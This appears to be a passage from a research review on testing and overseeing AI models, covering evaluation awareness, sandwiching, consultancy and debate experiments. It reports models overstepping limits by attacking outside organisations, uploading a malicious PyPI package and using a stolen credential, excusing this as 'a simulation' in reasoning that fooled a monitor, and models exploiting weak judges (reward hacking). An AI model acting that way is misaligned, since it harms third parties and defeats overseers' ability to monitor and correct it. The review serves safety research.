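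The argument relies on an analogy between people and models, which have different strengths. A model can infer a surprising amount about where a text came from and might use this to decide what to investigate next. The classifier doesn't reproduce that process, because it receives only what people chose to look at. Hiring experts to explore realistic settings is also expensive, and nobody expects them to set a limit for a model far more capable than they are.

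Average accuracy could also be misleading. Suppose half the settings are real, and a model can identify 1% of the real ones with certainty but guesses at random on everything else. It would be right 50.25% of the time, and distinguishing that from chance would take an impractically large experiment. Yet over 10,000 real tasks, the model would identify about 100 with certainty. The near-chance results on ordinary coding tasks don't rule this out either.

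### Mistaking the real world for a test

Evaluation awareness can make a failed test hard to interpret as well as a passed one. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was allowed, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they were, the result is weak evidence of what it would do to real targets.

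Claude models have attacked real targets during tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents in which a model had broken into outside organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August. In all four, Claude was looking for a hidden flag in an exercise built by an outside company. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

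Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it kept writing that it was in a simulation.

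Anthropic first took such remarks at face value and explained the incidents as close to operational failures, but it has since withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but kept attacking about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time without the task, were much more likely to recognise that the surroundings were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was less sure than it claimed.

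The other models reasoned differently. An unreleased research model tested at length whether its internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. It was much less likely to proceed when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

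Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there. Taraz and colleagues cite the institute's report, according to which the agents repeatedly explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people.

The incidents cast doubt on whether a model's written remarks about being tested show what it believes. A model that writes "This is a simulation" may sincerely think so, or it may be making an excuse to finish its task. The excuse can also fool other models. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was fake.

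Anthropic has tried to reproduce the behaviour safely. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In every case, the newer models had first stated that the setting was simulated. They were right, so the 30% could reflect either the bias seen in the incidents or an accurate judgement that the exercise was harmless. Anthropic had not found signs of misalignment this severe in its tests before release, and it had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

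### How the incidents changed Anthropic's assessment

In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low instead of very low, because the incidents had made the company less certain. It also agreed to an independent investigation of the incidents by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR had previously reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

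The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This access can help establish what the models did and why, but it doesn't provide a better test. Anthropic says nobody yet knows how to build alignment tests whose results are representative of how an AI system behaves in real use.

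## Sandwiching experiments and the supply of correct answers

Even if AI models couldn't recognise tests, somebody would still have to grade their answers, and many of the questions on which people most need advice have no answer key. This would matter much less if a questioner could get correct answers out of an adviser that might be lying. But to test a method for doing this, people have to know whether its answers are correct.

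In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model has more relevant knowledge than one group of people and less than a group of experts. The less knowledgeable group tries to get good answers from the model, and the experts then grade the answers. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, an early language model that held far more information about illness than most people do but tended to write like a random internet user. She agreed with a commenter that the experts should not take part in the training or supply data for it.

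The non-experts are in the same position as a questioner with 900 answers they can't check, but the experimenter can check their answers because the experts know the correct ones. Sandwiching therefore uses known-answer checks to test the method of questioning instead of the adviser. If people without medical training got correct answers to 290 of 300 randomly chosen medical questions, their method would probably work about as well on similar questions, as long as the model kept behaving the same way. As in any audit, the result applies only to the set of questions the sample was drawn from, which here contains only questions that doctors can answer.

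Another commenter doubted that the problem would be easy to solve, since businesses have had it for centuries. A firm's owner knows what a contract should achieve but relies on a lawyer to write it. The commenter expected that an owner who was also an expert on contracts would end up with a much better one.

### Asking a chatbot for help

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic, with the answer keys to existing multiple-choice questions in place of experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes to answer these. Five people worked on each set and could question a chatbot, now long out of date, however they liked.

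| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. But the experiment was easier than real oversight in one important way, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which of their tactics worked. The researchers also left out one person from each group who had done better alone than the model did, because those people didn't count as non-experts for this experiment.

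The participants' answers would have made a poor answer key. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. A key made from those 84 answers would contain about 16 errors. If a key's errors are predictable, an adviser can score higher by saying what the questioner believes than by answering correctly.

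### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found that longer conversations on MMLU were associated with wrong answers. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have gained some of their advantage simply by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the others.

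A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain on MMLU. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess among four options on the rest, which gives the 57% they scored alone. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right 57% of the time, they will score about 75%, which matches the actual figure. The calculation assumes that people can tell what they know and that the model does as well on the questions they don't know as on the others, which is probably generous. The transcripts don't settle the matter, because people may simply have talked longer about harder questions.

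Deferring is a bad way to supervise an adviser that might lie. If the adviser lied on every question the person didn't know, the person's score would fall to 43%, which is worse than guessing. The strategy also helps less as models improve, because people know fewer things that the model doesn't.

On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between a conversation's length and its success. Asking the model questions with known answers would have been little use there, since nobody could know the answers without reading the story. Participants instead asked the model for quotations and searched the text for them. The gain on QuALITY is more encouraging, but it depended on a source that the model couldn't alter and in which a claim was hard to find but easy to check.

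Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. When the researchers had asked the model these questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. People who only talked to the model scored 69%, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its original answers. Those who first read its arguments for both options scored 73%, not significantly different from 75%.

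The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), shows why questioning the model didn't improve participants' accuracy. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, often by getting it to contradict itself. But their overall score of 71% implies that they failed to accept about 100 of its 576 correct answers. Reading both arguments helped people when the model was wrong, but it also made them less inclined to follow the model in general.

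In the main experiment, people had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then had about 20 minutes to research online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. This group scored 73% and the others 74%. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so neither group did better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

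Their research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. The suggestions did little to correct this, perhaps because they were often poor. Experts thought only 39% of those offered for the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. GPT-4 was not trying to mislead participants, but an adviser that was could choose errors that 20 minutes of research wouldn't expose.

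Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods and say their results reveal little about whether more elaborate ones would work. Their benchmark is "open consultancy", in which the model chooses the answer it favours and argues for it. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any other method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

### Debates with one side assigned to mislead

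In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that whenever one side lies, the other will show the judge where the lie is.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns each of up to 100 words, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate. When a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was false half the time, accuracy stayed about the same (51% before and 49% after).

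The rise of 16 percentage points is partly due to the design. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, which left many errors to correct. The final 58% is still low for anyone who has to act on the answer, since a coin toss would score 50%. Groups did better, with a weighted vote raising accuracy from 46% to 65%. When the researchers asked about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but that rise could easily have been due to chance.

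AI judges were less consistent. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been due to chance. Panels of AI judges didn't reliably help. When the judges were all copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. The reverse was true of more varied panels.

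These results don't resolve Recchia and colleagues' challenge, because the single adviser in this study had to defend whatever answer the researchers assigned it. In open consultancy, the adviser gives its own answer, which is usually correct if the model is good.

### Critics free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made that fairer comparison, though with AI judges. No model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

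The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models that Elasky and colleagues tried, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale up to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference. It was about as good as the judge at spotting errors, and judges did much less checking of their own when they had a critic. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge treats its objections as claims to verify. They present this as a hypothesis because they tested only five combinations.

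Further rounds of argument after the first critique didn't change the judge's accuracy, so the method takes little effort to run. This also suggests that the benefit comes from having a second, competent opinion, and the benefit might disappear if the critique were meant to mislead the judge.

Other researchers have used debate during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares two ways of training a Gemini model with a weaker Gemini model as its judge. When the model answered alone, it soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its real performance got worse. When a critic could attack its answers, the judge stayed accurate throughout training. The model exploited an even weaker judge faster, but another round of debate made up for this. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, on mathematical reasoning, in which debate training raised accuracy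 but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Chess with an adviser who may want you to lose

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed an experiment in which a chess player receives advice from a program that plays much better than they do. The program's goal, chosen at random, is for the player either to win or to lose. The player knows the odds but not the result, and a hostile program is likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

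The researchers suggested training AI players for every role, then finding the lowest probability of a friendly adviser at which the advice is still useful. A threshold of 40% would be worse than one of 20%. To measure the effect of the advice, they would have the player choose a move before hearing any advice, then keep that move or switch to a suggested one.

A hostile adviser in this game can't just recommend terrible moves, because the player would stop listening. It has to find moves that look good but turn out badly several turns later. A friendly adviser also has trouble persuading a weaker player, because the best move may look absurd to that player and a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can.

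Correct answers are also easier to get in chess. Programs now play far better than any person, so an experimenter can use them to grade advice that no human expert could judge, and can choose how much stronger to make the adviser than the player.

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a later, similar game with human advisers. A fairly weak player called Alex played a computer with the help of three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. Alex won, but afterwards he put a 70% probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser.

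That liar had planned to give good advice, earn Alex's trust and betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he could. He once invented a danger to Alex's queen to talk him out of a move that all three advisers thought was good. Later analysis showed that the danger was real and that the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake. The honest adviser recommended a winning sacrifice that everybody found too suspicious to play.

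Alex had focused on judging the moves rather than the advisers, so he could win without knowing whom to trust. In a second game, a beginner with one honest adviser and two liars lost after one of the liars urged a disastrous capture while time was running out. Zane never organised a third game, and two are too few to show how often people would win. But the first shows that a questioner can get good results from advisers and still be wrong about which of them is honest.

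### What an assigned liar leaves open

The models in the experiments by Bowman and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues made honest mistakes. A method that copes with those may fail against an adviser that tailors its errors to the person checking. Models often recognise other tests, and a misaligned model that recognised a sandwiching experiment could cooperate with it, making the method look better than it is.

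Cotra discussed this objection in her proposal and accepted that her projects weren't designed to expose a model that behaves well only during training. She thought that milder forms of this behavior would probably appear first, giving researchers a chance to study them, and that much of the danger from AI comes from more ordinary failures.

Researchers can answer the objection more directly by assigning an adviser to deceive people. If people still reach the right answers, the method's success didn't depend on the adviser's goodwill. Carro and colleagues' debates and the chess games are tests of this kind.

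However, these experiments are a good test only if the liar is trying to persuade. Recchia and colleagues note that a model trained to be truthful may argue badly for a false answer. Carro and colleagues had to make their debaters stick to a consistent position, because otherwise the two might have ended up agreeing. A misaligned model could also lie badly on purpose, so that researchers would trust a method it knew how to defeat. Training debaters to win should make this harder. In one of the Gemini experiments, the incentives of debate overrode a prompt telling the model to be misaligned, although an aim given in a prompt is probably easier to override than one acquired in training.

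Assigned liars also lie far more often than a careful adviser would. When half the answers are false, judges have good reason to be suspicious. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people corrected 38% of the wrong answers and failed to accept 18% of the right ones. If they did as well with an adviser who lied in ten of 1,000 answers, they would catch about four of the lies and fail to accept nearly 180 true answers. They would soon learn that doubting the adviser was usually a mistake, and might then miss those four lies too.

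It is even harder to test an adviser on questions that no expert can answer. Experimenters can imitate such questions by hiding a text from the judge or limiting the time to read it, as Bowman and colleagues did, or by using chess programs to grade superhuman advice. In each case, a reliable source still has the answer, so an adviser that lies only when no such source exists will never lie in a sandwiching experiment. An adviser assigned to lie will do so, but the experiment then measures how well people detect lies about matters that somebody understands.

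Before relying on a method beyond that point, a questioner would want evidence that its accuracy holds steady as advisers get stronger. The evidence so far suggests that accuracy falls. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which a single adviser was assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer. More capable advisers persuaded judges more often, which made the judges less accurate. Elasky and colleagues report that Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight game in 2025. Debate did best against an opponent with a given advantage, but in all four games the overseer's success rate fell as the system it oversaw got stronger.
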